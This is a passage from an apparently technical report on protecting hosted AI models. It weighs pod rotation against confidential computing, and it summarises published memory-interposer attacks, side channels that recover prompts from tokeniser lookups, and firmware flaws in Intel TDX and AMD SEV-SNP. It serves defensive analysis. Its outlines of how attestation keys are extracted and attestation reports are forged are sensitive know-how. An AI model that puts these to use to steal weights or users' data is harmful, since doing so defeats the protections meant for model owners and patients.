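| 15 seconds (warm standby) | 0.4% | 1.7% |
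| 50 seconds (under 10 billion weights) | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| 160 seconds (about 70 billion) | 4.4% | 18% |
| 300 seconds (over 400 billion) | 8.3% | 33% |

For the largest models, hourly rotation with ordinary start-up times could lose more capacity than a well-tuned confidential server does. Rotation loses little capacity only if the model is small, the interval is long or the operator has made restarts fast.

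Averages also leave out the spare hardware that rotation needs. To avoid an interruption, the new pod has to load the model before the old one stops, so it needs its own GPUs. A hospital running one copy of a model that takes 300 seconds to load would have to buy a second set of GPUs or accept a five-minute outage every hour. A service with ten copies can replace them one after another in 50 minutes of each hour, so it needs only one spare set, which adds 10% to its hardware.

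Loading the weights accounts for only a small part of the start-up time. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) timed a recent version of vLLM starting a 7-billion-weight model on a server that hadn't run it before. Start-up took 74 seconds, of which loading the weights took 7. Compiling the model took 24 seconds, setting up vLLM's engine took 17, working out how much memory to give the attention cache took 13, and starting the first process took 7.5. Recording CUDA graphs took most of the rest.

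The CAIRN system compiles once and shares the result among servers. It also keeps "warm containers" that have finished all the setup that doesn't depend on the model. For models with 1 to 14 billion weights, this cut start-up time from 57–85 seconds to 11–21 seconds, which makes R6's 15 seconds plausible for small models.

Each model start uses up a warm standby, and building a replacement from scratch took 14 seconds in Kim and colleagues' tests. Building it while another model was starting slowed that start by two to four seconds. CAIRN avoids most of this overhead by copying a process that has already done the setup.

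These shortcuts can also weaken rotation's protection. A cache of compiled code remains after a pod is deleted, so if an intruder can alter it, the next pod will run the intruder's code, as it would from a poisoned image. The operator should make the cache read-only for running pods, or build it in advance and ship it with the image. A standby's age also matters, because a process that has waited in memory for a day is no longer fresh.

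Rotation also interrupts users unless the operator stops sending new requests to the old pod and lets it finish the answers in progress. At 22 milliseconds per token, roughly what Asad and Grunseid measured for a busy model with 120 billion weights, an answer of 2,048 tokens takes about 45 seconds. The old and new pods both occupy GPUs during that time.

Open conversations then continue on a pod that has none of their attention cache, so the model has to reread them. *InstantInfer* gives 0.08 to 0.81 seconds for a model to read 1,000 tokens and begin its answer. If that time grows in proportion to length, a 30,000-token conversation would pause for 2 to 24 seconds at each rotation. If the operator rotates many pods together, all their conversations have to be reread at once, so staggering the restarts helps here too.

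### Rotating a confidential service

Confidential computing slows each restart, mainly because the processor has to encrypt the weights on their way to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid report that weights load at 3.5 GB per second with protection and 51.6 GB per second without it. They say this matters only at load time, since the weights then stay in the GPU. Rotation repeats the load at every interval.

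Elsewhere the same paper gives about 10 GB per second for protected transfers, and it doesn't explain the difference. The program may have sent the weights in small pieces. In the paper's tests, transfers of 64 KB ran at 1.9 GB per second, 256 KB at 4.9 and 64 MB at 9.6, so a piece size somewhere between 64 and 256 KB would give about 3.5. Competition between threads could also contribute, because the encryption for each GPU runs on one processor core at a time. With 16 threads sharing a GPU, loading speed fell from 10.2 to 5.4 GB per second.

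Suppose a model of 1 TB is split over eight GPUs that load in parallel, 125 GB each. The loading times are:

- 2.4 seconds without protection, or 0.07% of an hour
- 12.5 seconds with protection at 10 GB per second, or 0.35%
- 36 seconds with protection at 3.5 GB per second, or 1%

These times assume that storage can supply the weights fast enough, which for the unprotected case means 413 GB per second in total. Few servers could read from disk that fast. In Kim and colleagues' test, a single local disk delivered a 7-billion-weight model at only about 2 GB per second. If storage supplies 10 GB per second to the whole server, the 1 TB model takes about 100 seconds to load with or without encryption. Encryption slows loading noticeably when the operator keeps the weights ready in the server's memory.

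Restarting the virtual machine as well takes longer, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure it. *Towards Trust Proof for Secure Confidential Virtual Machines* (2024) reports that an ordinary confidential machine on AMD hardware took about 21 seconds to boot, or 46 with an encrypted disk image and the paper's own security additions. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) reports that a TDX machine without a GPU took 90 seconds to reboot, load its model and be ready to answer.

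Attestation is quick by comparison. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds for the processor and GPU together. Their verifier ran on the same server, with Intel's certificates already downloaded, and skipped some checks that their pre-production hardware couldn't pass. A remote verifier would take somewhat longer.

The table adds these times for the 1 TB model, using the slower loading speed. The 67 seconds for the serving program's own setup comes from Kim and colleagues' test of a 7-billion-weight model, and is a low estimate for a model this large.

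| Step | Pod on an ordinary server | Pod in a running confidential virtual machine | New confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the virtual machine | None | None | 21–90 s |
| Attestation | None | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Load 1 TB of weights | 2.4 s | 36 s | 36 s |
| Set up the serving program | 67 s | 67 s | 67 s |
| Total | 70 s | 104 s | 125–194 s |
| Share of an hourly interval | 1.9% | 2.9% | 3.5–5.4% |

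The figures come from different machines, so the totals are only a guide, but the differences between columns are informative. Adding protection to hourly pod rotation takes about one more percentage point of GPU time. Replacing the whole virtual machine takes up to 3.5 points more than rotating an ordinary pod. A service that used both defences and rotated its pods hourly would lose about 6% of its capacity, including the 3% that the tuned B200 server lost while running.

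Faster start-up would make encryption a larger share of the restart time. *Tangram* (2025) combined three existing methods of speeding up start-up, including one that loads the weights faster. Loading was still the largest part of the remaining delay, and it grew in proportion to model size. If an operator cut the serving program's setup to 10 seconds, an ordinary pod could restart with the 1 TB model in about 12 seconds and a protected one in about 47.

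In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues used one H100 to serve three models of 16 to 27 GB in turn, so the GPU had to swap models whenever requests called for a different one. Throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential computing, which means that protection reduced it by 31–41%. Once a model was loaded, it processed requests equally fast in both modes. Even without protection, the GPU spent less than half its time answering requests, mostly because it was loading models. A service that rotates one model every hour loads far less often, so the slowdown should mainly concern operators who share a confidential GPU among many models or rotate every few minutes.

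Another risk of rotating pods inside a long-lived confidential virtual machine is that earlier programs may leave the GPU in a faulty state that slows later ones. This happened in one of Asad and Grunseid's early runs, which showed a 16% loss on a workload that really lost 2%. They rebooted before every later measurement and regard the fault as a testing problem, not something to expect in normal service. Because pod rotation also runs one program after another on the same GPU, an operator should compare throughput before and after a few rotations. If it drops, replacing the whole virtual machine may be worth the extra minute.

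## Attacks by someone who can touch the server

Until 2025, companies that relied on confidential computing often argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could attack a server's memory directly. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone who taps the wires between a processor and its memory can track which memory addresses a protected program uses. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) trace an earlier cost estimate of about $170,000 to that work and call the estimate far too high. They and other researchers have since attacked confidential servers with equipment costing less than $1,000, and in one case less than $50.

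The main equipment is an interposer, a board that fits between a memory module and its slot. All four recent attacks require someone to open the server and insert one. They also require control of the host's operating system or hypervisor. A dishonest operator has both kinds of access. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* cites a time of three minutes for one of the attacks.

### Reading the memory traffic

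WireTap and TEE.fail are passive attacks, in which the board reads memory traffic without changing it. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University led both. Both attacks exploit deterministic encryption, which always turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext. Intel (2025) explains that an attacker can use this to build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to values. The method works for data with few possible values.

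A signing key is a long random number, so the attacker can't look it up directly. But a signing program processes its secrets a few bits at a time, and each group of bits selects one entry from a short table in memory. An attacker who recognises those entries by their ciphertext can work out the bits. Intel's attestation uses a signature scheme called ECDSA, which picks a new secret number k for each signature. Anyone who learns k can calculate the private key d:

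d = (s × k − h) / r

Here r and s are the two halves of the signature, h is the hash of the signed message, and the arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime number. The attacker can know everything on the right except k, so watching a single signature is enough.

WireTap is an attack on SGX on Intel's third-generation Xeon servers, which use older DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost of the second-hand electronics at under $1,000. The researchers slowed the memory traffic and extracted the server's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. With that key, an attacker can sign a report falsely stating that a program is running inside SGX.

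In October 2025, TEE.fail did the same to servers with DDR5, the current type of memory, again for under $1,000. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. The equipment could monitor only one of the server's 16 or more memory channels, so Chuang and colleagues modified the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. They extracted the key that underpins both SGX and TDX attestation from a machine that Intel's attestation still rated as fully up to date, so installing every available patch would not have prevented the theft.

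The damage extends beyond the server that the attacker opened, because the attacker can use the stolen key to sign a TDX report for software on any computer, including one with no confidential computing hardware.

AMD's attestation key was safer in these tests because AMD's security processor does the signing, whereas Intel's signing program runs in main memory. But Chuang and colleagues did extract a different signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. Those processors hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but a board on the memory connection can still read it. OpenSSL's signing code runs in constant time so that its timing reveals nothing about the key, but this didn't prevent the attack.

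### How a stolen Intel key undermines the GPU

TEE.fail broke the processor attestation that a customer needs in order to trust an NVIDIA GPU's own report. It didn't break anything inside the GPU. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, the GPU's report doesn't identify the virtual machine using the GPU. The customer relies on the virtual machine's attested software to link the two.

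An attacker with a stolen Intel key can run an unprotected server and forge a TDX report for it. The attacker then gets a valid GPU report from a different computer and presents the two together. A fresh nonce doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can forward it to the other GPU when requesting the report. Both reports pass, and the customer sends data to a server where the attacker can read everything.

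Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network for running containers under TDX. They broke two applications built on it, a host for programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran unprotected. The affected GPUs include the H100, H200, B100 and B200.

In the earlier example, the laboratory's key service would send the decryption key to the attacker, who could then decrypt all 500 GB of the model on an ordinary server. The doctor's notes would be exposed in the same way if the browser accepted the forged evidence.

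### Changing what the processor reads

Battering RAM and DDRop are active attacks, in which the board interferes with the memory. They exploit the lack of freshness checks, without which the processor cannot tell whether memory has returned the latest value.

Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a circuit board that makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory. The attacker can then use one address to copy or replace the ciphertext stored at the other. Intel and AMD processors check for such duplicates when a server starts, so the board creates them afterwards. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, reports that the board cost under $50. On servers with DDR4 memory, the researchers used it to read and change SGX's protected memory in plaintext on Intel processors and to falsify attestation for SEV-SNP on AMD processors.

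The redesigned commands in DDR5 made this trick impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), disclosed in September, describes another way, using a board that makes a memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it. The old value stays in place and still decrypts correctly. The parts cost $159, excluding assembly and the research behind the design. The attack affects TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX. It is the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

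On TDX, the attack targets the page tables. Only Intel's TDX module may edit them, and it prepares each new table by filling it with empty entries. The attacker places chosen data in that memory beforehand, and the board drops the module's writes. The table then holds the attacker's entries, which give the attacker's virtual machine access to any address in the server's memory. The attack doesn't require a bug in the victim's software.

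The attacker's next options depend on TDX's integrity mode. In the default mode, logical integrity, De Meulemeester and colleagues attacked another customer's virtual machine. TDX keeps a record of each machine's settings, including whether the host may use debugging commands to read its memory. The attacker can overwrite this record, but only with random noise, because the record is encrypted with the victim's key and the attacker's machine uses a different one. Each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on. Once debugging is on, the host copies the victim's memory in plaintext and restores the original record. The victim keeps running, and its attestation looks normal.

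That memory would include the notes and the session keys for the GPU. The stricter mode, cryptographic integrity, blocks this attack because data written with the wrong key fails the authentication check.

The second result holds in both modes. The attacker starts a virtual machine with software they chose and changes its launch measurement to that of a trusted program. The authentication check passes because the attacker's machine writes the new value with its own key, which is the correct one. The processor then signs a valid report containing the false measurement. If the hospital did this, it could obtain the laboratory's decryption key while running a program that copies the weights to disk.

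| Attack | Servers affected | Equipment cost | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of the attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under $50 | Secrecy and integrity of SGX memory, and SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of Intel's attestation key and of a signing key in an AMD virtual machine |
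| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | $159 in parts | Integrity of memory, and on TDX also secrecy (default mode) and attestation (both modes) |

It is unknown whether criminals or intelligence agencies have used any of these attacks. The researchers describe only their own demonstrations. A victim would have trouble noticing an attack, since a passive board leaves the data unchanged and a report signed with a stolen key looks genuine. The DDRop team has published its board designs and firmware, which saves a future attacker much of the development work.

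### The chip makers' reply

AMD responded to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel also considers such attacks out of scope, and they tell users to make sure they trust their cloud company.

AMD points to an earlier technical paper that set out the same limits. Its position is narrower than the Confidential Computing Consortium's scope, which includes attacks that watch traffic on a bus. It also weakens the usual sales argument that customers no longer need to trust whoever runs the server.

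Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe Microsoft Azure's and Google's confidential computing services as joint products of the chip makers and the cloud companies, in which the chip keeps out hostile software and the cloud company keeps out people with interposers. On this view, the chip makers' reply is reasonable wherever someone trustworthy guards the building.

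### A large cloud, a small rental firm and a customer's own premises

The reply applies best to a large cloud company. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) argues that such a company would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. *Attestable Audit* (2026) adds that cloud companies tightly control their data centres and often keep the locations secret. A large company can also give rack access and host administration to different people, so a rogue technician would need an accomplice.

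De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways an attacker could get physical access to a server: using an insider such as a technician or contractor, planting a board while the server is in transit, or obtaining a legal order. Splitting duties among a company's staff doesn't help against a government that can order the whole company to cooperate.

Guards at the cloud company's building also can't stop an attacker who uses a server somewhere else. Suppose a thief copies the laboratory's encrypted weights from cloud storage, buys a suitable Intel server and extracts its attestation key at home. If the thief can reach the laboratory's key service, and the service accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, the thief can use a forged report to get the decryption key. The laboratory needs to check whose processor signed the report as well as whether the signature is valid.

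At a small GPU rental firm, the same few employees may have both the administrator passwords and the keys to the racks, so one dishonest employee could carry out the whole attack. The firm also has less reputation to lose than a large cloud company, and an attacker may offer more for a valuable model than the firm earns in a year.

The customer may not know which kind of firm is running the server. Rezabek and colleagues point out that a company offering a service knows where its workloads run, but its users can't confirm this from ordinary attestation. The problem is worst in blockchain networks that let anyone add a server if it passes attestation. Chuang and colleagues attacked one such network, Secret, whose validating servers all share a master key, so breaking into one server exposed the whole network's secrets. An AI laboratory that gives the same decryption key to every site takes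 a similar risk, because a thief needs to break into only the least protected site.

Protection is hardest when the server is on the customer's own premises. When the hospital runs the laboratory's model in its own building, it doesn't need protection from itself, so its patients' notes are about as safe as its other records. But the laboratory's weights are held by the one party that might want to copy them. The hospital controls the host software and the building, and can work on the server for months without interruption. In this case, the chip makers' reply excludes the attacker the laboratory worries about.

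*Attestable Audit* makes this argument about a related arrangement, in which attested programs build and check proprietary software. It concludes that a party with a reason to cheat shouldn't have physical access to the machine, even if the hardware would stop them under the official threat model. It recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud company with no interest in either side's secrets. Using a neutral host, however, loses much of the benefit of running a model on the customer's premises.

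### Redesigning memory encryption

A full repair needs new hardware. Encryption that produces a different ciphertext on every write would defeat the dictionaries behind WireTap and TEE.fail. A freshness check would let the processor detect the old data that Battering RAM and DDRop rely on. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated a microcode update can't change the memory encryption engine in existing processors, and they expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

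Chuang and colleagues say Intel gave up both protections to raise SGX's limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The Battering RAM researchers gave The Hacker News (2025) the same explanation for both companies' designs. A new design would have to restore the lost protections without the memory overhead and slowdown they used to cause. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a hardware fix isn't realistic as of 2026.

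Operators of Intel servers can switch TDX to cryptographic integrity in the meantime. This protects other customers' virtual machines from DDRop's debugging attack, but not from a forged measurement. It doesn't stop TEE.fail either, because that attack reads data without changing it, and an authentication code detects only changes.

### Proving where a server is

If the hardware can't withstand an attack with an interposer, the customer can at least check that the server belongs to an organisation likely to keep attackers away from it. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services began adding such checks after TEE.fail.

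*TEE Anchor* uses the permanent identification number in each processor. The organisation that owns the server signs a certificate containing this number. During attestation, the customer's verifier compares it with the number in the processor's report or the chip maker's certificate. The numbers match only if the report comes from the processor named in the owner's certificate. A thief using a key stolen from a server at home would fail this test, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to a different processor.

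The check adds about five milliseconds, a tiny fraction of the time that attesting a processor and GPU already takes. The organisation's main work is keeping its list accurate. It has to issue a certificate for each new server and revoke it when the server breaks, leaves the building or is compromised. Firmware updates change the attestation key but not the chip's number, so they don't require new certificates.

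Several other methods do a similar job. The comparison comes largely from *TEE Anchor*, whose author, Ao Sakurai, has an obvious interest in the result.

| Method | Who vouches for the server | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD processors only, and apparently not open to other organisations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The server's owner | Intel processors only |
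| *TEE Anchor* | The server's owner | About 5 milliseconds per check, and an up-to-date list of certificates |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a separate security chip | 300–550 milliseconds per signature, with a prototype only on Intel |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance registry | Several organisations jointly | Costly checks, such as witnesses visiting the server, and a majority vote |

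Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance, which uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that records what software the host has loaded. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and the protocol links the TPM's record to the measurements in the confidential virtual machine's attestation. A customer who rents the whole server can also verify the hypervisor, which *TEE Anchor* doesn't check. But the TPM is another component that attackers can target. Rezabek and colleagues say that if the link fails, the customer still has the ordinary protection of confidential computing.

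None of these methods can detect tampering by the organisation that vouches for the server. If the hospital certifies its own machines, the certificates only confirm to the laboratory that the machines belong to the hospital. The methods also don't protect against someone who extracted the attestation key before delivery, because that person could use it after the organisation had certified the processor. *TEE Anchor* relies on the buyer's control of its suppliers to prevent this, and suggests resetting a new server's attestation secrets where the hardware allows it.

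With proof of location, the customer therefore has to trust the operator again to guard its machines and keep an honest list of them. This is less trust than ordinary hosting requires, because the customer still doesn't have to trust every administrator who can log in to the host.

### Guarding the machine

Before a server is running, an operator can inspect new memory modules, seal the case and require two people to be present whenever someone opens it. These measures, along with guards and cameras, are easier for a company that can spread the cost over thousands of servers than for one with a single rack. A small firm may do better to rent confidential servers from a large cloud company and use proof of location to show its customers where the servers are.

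Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory connection so that old laboratory equipment could keep up, which gave defenders some chance of detecting them by monitoring memory speed. DDRop's board runs at full speed, so this check doesn't catch it. The attacker also needs to visit the server only once and can then do the rest through software.

The board stays in its slot when rotation restarts a pod or virtual machine. Even a very short rotation interval wouldn't protect Intel's attestation key, because TEE.fail can extract it from a single signature.

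## What a hostile host can learn or exploit by software

A hostile administrator can also attack a confidential virtual machine without opening the server. The host's software can't read the machine's memory, but it still supplies that memory, decides when the machine runs and shares the processor's caches with it. It can therefore observe which parts of memory the machine uses and when, and how much data it exchanges with the GPU. These indirect sources of information are called side channels.

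Suppose a program looks up each word of the doctor's message in an encrypted table. An observer who knows where each word's entry is stored and sees which entries the program reads can reconstruct the message without decrypting anything. Intel and AMD both exclude this kind of side channel from the protections they promise for their confidential machines.

### What TDXRay recovered

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a host can see of a virtual machine's memory use on Intel's TDX, at two levels of detail. At the coarser level, the host could tell which page (a block of 4 KB or 2 MB) the virtual machine touched. TDX lets the host make pages temporarily unavailable, because cloud operators need to rearrange memory, and a virtual machine that needs such a page stops until the host restores it. At the finer level, signals from the processor's caches showed which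 64-byte lines within a page the virtual machine had used. The method worked without any change to the software inside the virtual machine.

The team first tested the cache signals on an old AES encryption routine whose memory accesses depend on the key. Two of the signals revealed the targeted part of the key in all 1,000 trials, in under a fifth of a second each. The encryption library OpenSSL disables this routine by default because it is known to leak, so the result shows how clear the signals are and doesn't mean that current encryption is broken.

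The language-model test targeted the tokeniser, the program that cuts a prompt into tokens. It looks up each token's number in a large table, and it normally runs on the main processor even when the model runs on a GPU. To interpret the lookups, an attacker needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights. The vocabulary is usually public, and a company that fine-tunes a public model normally leaves the vocabulary unchanged.

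The team ran two small models in a TDX machine and observed each prompt once. The prompts were 500 single-sentence questions and 500 invented personal profiles with names, addresses and card details.

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between recovered and original questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| US Social Security numbers recovered exactly | 90.8% | 99.8% |
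| Complete card details recovered exactly | 79.2% | 93.6% |

Many of the errors were small, such as a slash in place of a full stop in an address. Tokenising a question took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma while under observation, so a user would hardly notice the delay.

These were laboratory tests on a virtual machine with one processor core. Both models had about a billion weights and ran without a GPU. A busy service that tokenises many prompts at once would probably produce traces that are harder to separate, but the paper includes no such test.

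Before the attack, the team also had to find where the table's entries were in memory, which took about six hours for Llama and required sending the service thousands of prompts. The positions stay the same only until the program restarts, so hourly rotation would interrupt this search long before it finished. But Hornetz and colleagues call their search unoptimised and describe faster ones, and a hostile operator can postpone the restarts.

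### Hiding the lookups

Neither Intel nor AMD announced a patch, and both leave the problem to software developers. Intel replied in a security announcement named after the paper, *TDXRay* (2026), that software inside the protected machine can mitigate the attack by following Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD, in a bulletin also titled *TDXRay* (2026), called the techniques already known and outside the scope of SEV-SNP, and recommended that developers avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

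Hornetz and colleagues suggest several hardware and firmware changes. Intel could let customers switch off page blocking for machines that don't need it, or redesign the cache so that the host's accesses no longer interfere with the virtual machine's. A monitor inside the virtual machine could also look for unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses, which would reveal the spying but not prevent it.

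A developer can prevent this leak in software by keeping the tokeniser's table in oblivious RAM (ORAM), which stores data so that the pattern of reads doesn't show which entry the program looked up. Hornetz and colleagues found that this made lookups 53 to 369 times slower. They considered the slowdown acceptable because each token still took only microseconds.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) disagreed in *OTRO* after testing a similar design in a complete service. The design roughly tripled the average wait for the first token of an answer, and in the worst case made it five times as long. Moving the tokeniser to the GPU, where the host can't watch its memory use, was no solution either, because it ran 632 times slower there.

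OTRO uses an older form of ORAM that stores the table in a secret, shuffled order. For each lookup, the program scans a short list of recently used entries and reads one slot that it hasn't read since the last shuffle. If the wanted entry is already on the list, the program reads a dummy slot instead, so every lookup looks the same from outside. After a fixed number of lookups, the program runs out of unread slots and has to reshuffle the whole table, which is slow.

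A tokeniser's table never changes while the service runs. OTRO can therefore keep dozens of copies, each shuffled differently, and use one while it reshuffles others. The copies take up 1.2 to 2.4 GB of memory. OTRO also cuts long prompts into chunks, so the GPU can start on the first chunk while the processor tokenises the next.

Lee and colleagues tested OTRO on a TDX machine with an H100 and four models of 4 to 12 billion weights. With 2,000-word prompts, three of the models took about twice as long to produce the first token as they did without protection, but the wait was still only about a quarter of a second. With 100,000-word prompts, the same three models started answering 2–4% sooner than with an ordinary tokeniser. That comparison favours OTRO, because the ordinary tokeniser processed the whole prompt before the GPU began.

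The fourth model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, still took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long on prompts above 16,000 words, because its GPU work finished too quickly to mask the time spent reshuffling. In a separate load test with Llama, total throughput stayed within 2% of the unprotected service. OTRO also hides the lookups that turn the model's output back into text, with almost no slowdown.

A host can still see how long a prompt is. Lee and colleagues calculated that if an attacker already has a list of 20,000 possible prompts, length alone narrows it to about 46 candidates on average. The number of lookups would narrow it to three, so OTRO adds dummy lookups to bring the figure back to about 46. Long prompts remain easy to identify from such a list because few have exactly the same length. But a doctor's newly written notes wouldn't be on the list, and their length reveals little about their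 contents.

### What the GPU connection gives away

The GPU has its own side channels. Gu and colleagues examined the shared memory through which the driver sends management commands to an H100. The commands' contents were encrypted, but their headers and the records that organise the queue were in plaintext. A host can see when the driver sends a command, how many blocks it occupies and how far the GPU has got through the queue. When a command occupies more than one block, the host can identify its type with high accuracy from the number of blocks.

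The time a transfer takes also reveals something about its size. The team timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU's system processor over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The driver also signs but doesn't encrypt the commands that wipe GPU memory, so the host can read them and tell when the GPU is clearing memory that a program has released.

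A hostile host can also tamper with some of the plaintext. It might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder genuine commands by changing the markers that show the current position in the queue, but it can't forge new commands. Gu and colleagues consider this a partial loss of integrity, but they don't report using it to damage a workload or steal data.

All these findings concern management traffic. They could help a host work out when a service starts up or frees memory, but the team recovered no prompts or weights from them. Prompts and weights travel through CUDA's closed-source code, and the paper lists the security of that route as unknown. A host could probably estimate a model's size from how much ciphertext passes through the bounce buffers at start-up.

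The team reported its findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the remaining plaintext and making transfer times independent of size. The paper describes one change in later drivers, which give memory wiping two keys of its own. Earlier drivers signed the wiping commands with a key from another channel. The second key is meant for encryption but isn't used yet, so NVIDIA may be planning to encrypt the wiping commands too.

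Another customer's program can also pick up timing signals, at least on ordinary servers. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) used one GPU to estimate the length of answers from a model on another GPU in the same server. They didn't test confidential mode, and the signal disappeared when data passed through a bounce buffer, as it does on current confidential GPUs. The study therefore isn't evidence that confidential services leak this way.

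### Why the weights are harder to reach

The tokeniser leaks prompts because it reads different table entries for different words. A matrix multiplication inside the model, however, reads the same weights in the same order whatever their values, so a record of the addresses doesn't reveal those values. Gu and colleagues cite earlier research that reconstructed models by tapping a server's memory and PCIe connections, but confidential computing now encrypts both.

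The tokeniser attack was the only software attack described here that recovered users' text from a protected language model, and none extracted a model's weights. The greater danger to the weights is that their decryption key leaks. A program can leak a key through its pattern of memory use, as the old AES routine did, and a flaw in the system that protects the virtual machine's memory can also expose one.

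### Flaws in the protecting firmware

Two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP, Heracles and Relocate-Vote, exploited a legitimate function that lets hypervisors request that a protected page be moved, so they can manage memory efficiently. AMD's hardware decrypts the page at its old address and re-encrypts it for the new one. The Hacker News quotes David Lie of the University of Toronto as saying that a malicious hypervisor can learn recurring patterns in the data by repeating this many times.

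The underlying weakness is AMD's deterministic encryption, and moving pages lets the hypervisor choose which addresses to compare. The Hacker News reported in 2025 that AMD had released mitigations for both attacks. TDX avoids this problem by hiding the ciphertext from the hypervisor, which AMD's newer chips can also do.

Intel has had to repair TDX's defence against single-stepping more than once. In single-stepping, a host interrupts a virtual machine after every instruction to get a far more detailed record of what the machine is doing. The TDX module tries to detect this and, when it does, lets the machine run a random number of instructions before the host regains control. Hornetz and colleagues report that researchers defeated the first version in 2024 by slowing the processor's clock, which misled the detector. Intel replaced the detector with a check that counts instructions.

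*TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) then showed that the random numbers in the new version were predictable. Virtual machines that take turns on a processor core share the state of the random number generator, so an attacker can work out that state from their own confidential machine. The attack could single-step another machine with more than 99.99% accuracy, which is higher than with no defence.

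Intel has announced plans to fix this flaw too. The attack is slow, taking about 3.7 milliseconds per instruction. A million instructions would take about an hour instead of the usual millisecond or less, so a simple time limit on the program would expose the attack.

More flaws are likely as the firmware grows. Version 1.5 of the TDX module has 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026). The additions let operators move a running confidential machine to another server and let customers run virtual machines inside it. Earlier reviews by Google, Microsoft and Intel found several vulnerabilities in both versions. New functions can also widen side channels even if they contain no bugs. For example, TDX lets the host block pages partly to support moving a running machine.

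Intel and AMD can fix many firmware flaws with an update, unlike the weakness in memory encryption that interposers exploit. But an update protects the model owner only once the key service rejects attestation reports from the older firmware.

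## Which attackers each defence stops

Confidential computing and rotation mostly stop different attackers. A TEE keeps the host out of the workload's memory for as long as the workload runs, but doesn't protect the data from an intruder inside the workload. Rotation removes that intruder at the next restart but leaves the host's access unchanged. The table compares them for the six kinds of attacker a hosted model faces.

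| Attacker | Confidential computing | Rotation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attacker who exploits the inference program | Doesn't stop the intruder reading data | Removes the intruder at the next restart | The processor decrypts memory for any program inside the machine, while a new pod starts without the intruder's code |
| Thief with a stolen password or key | Stops a host login from reading memory, but not a login that can edit the key-release policy | No effect unless the operator also changes the password | The thief's access doesn't depend on any one pod |
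| Hostile host administrator | Blocks direct reading of memory, though side channels remain | No effect | The administrator can copy an ordinary pod's memory at any moment |
| Another tenant | Protects memory from a tenant on the same server, but not from one who probes a shared attention cache | Empties the cache, so guesses reveal only recent prompts | The cache is inside the protected machine and disappears with the pod |
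| Person with physical access | Stops simple tapping, but not an interposer combined with control of the host | No effect | The interposer stays in its slot |
| Someone who poisons the image | Withholds the key if the image differs from the approved one | Restarts the malicious code every time | Attestation compares the image with a reference value, while rotation reuses whatever image it has |

The two defences differ most clearly against a hostile administrator. On an ordinary server, the administrator can read the decrypted model from GPU memory as soon as the pod is ready. They don't need to break into the pod, hide code there or keep a connection open, so deleting the pod doesn't remove their access. If copying the weights takes longer than one rotation interval, they can finish from the next pod. An administrator who also runs the cluster can switch rotation off.

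Rotation does more than a TEE against a remote intruder, who has already entered the machine that holds the weights and prompts. A TEE does limit where the intruder can go next if each pod has its own virtual machine, because breaking out of the container gives access to that machine's kernel and not the host's.

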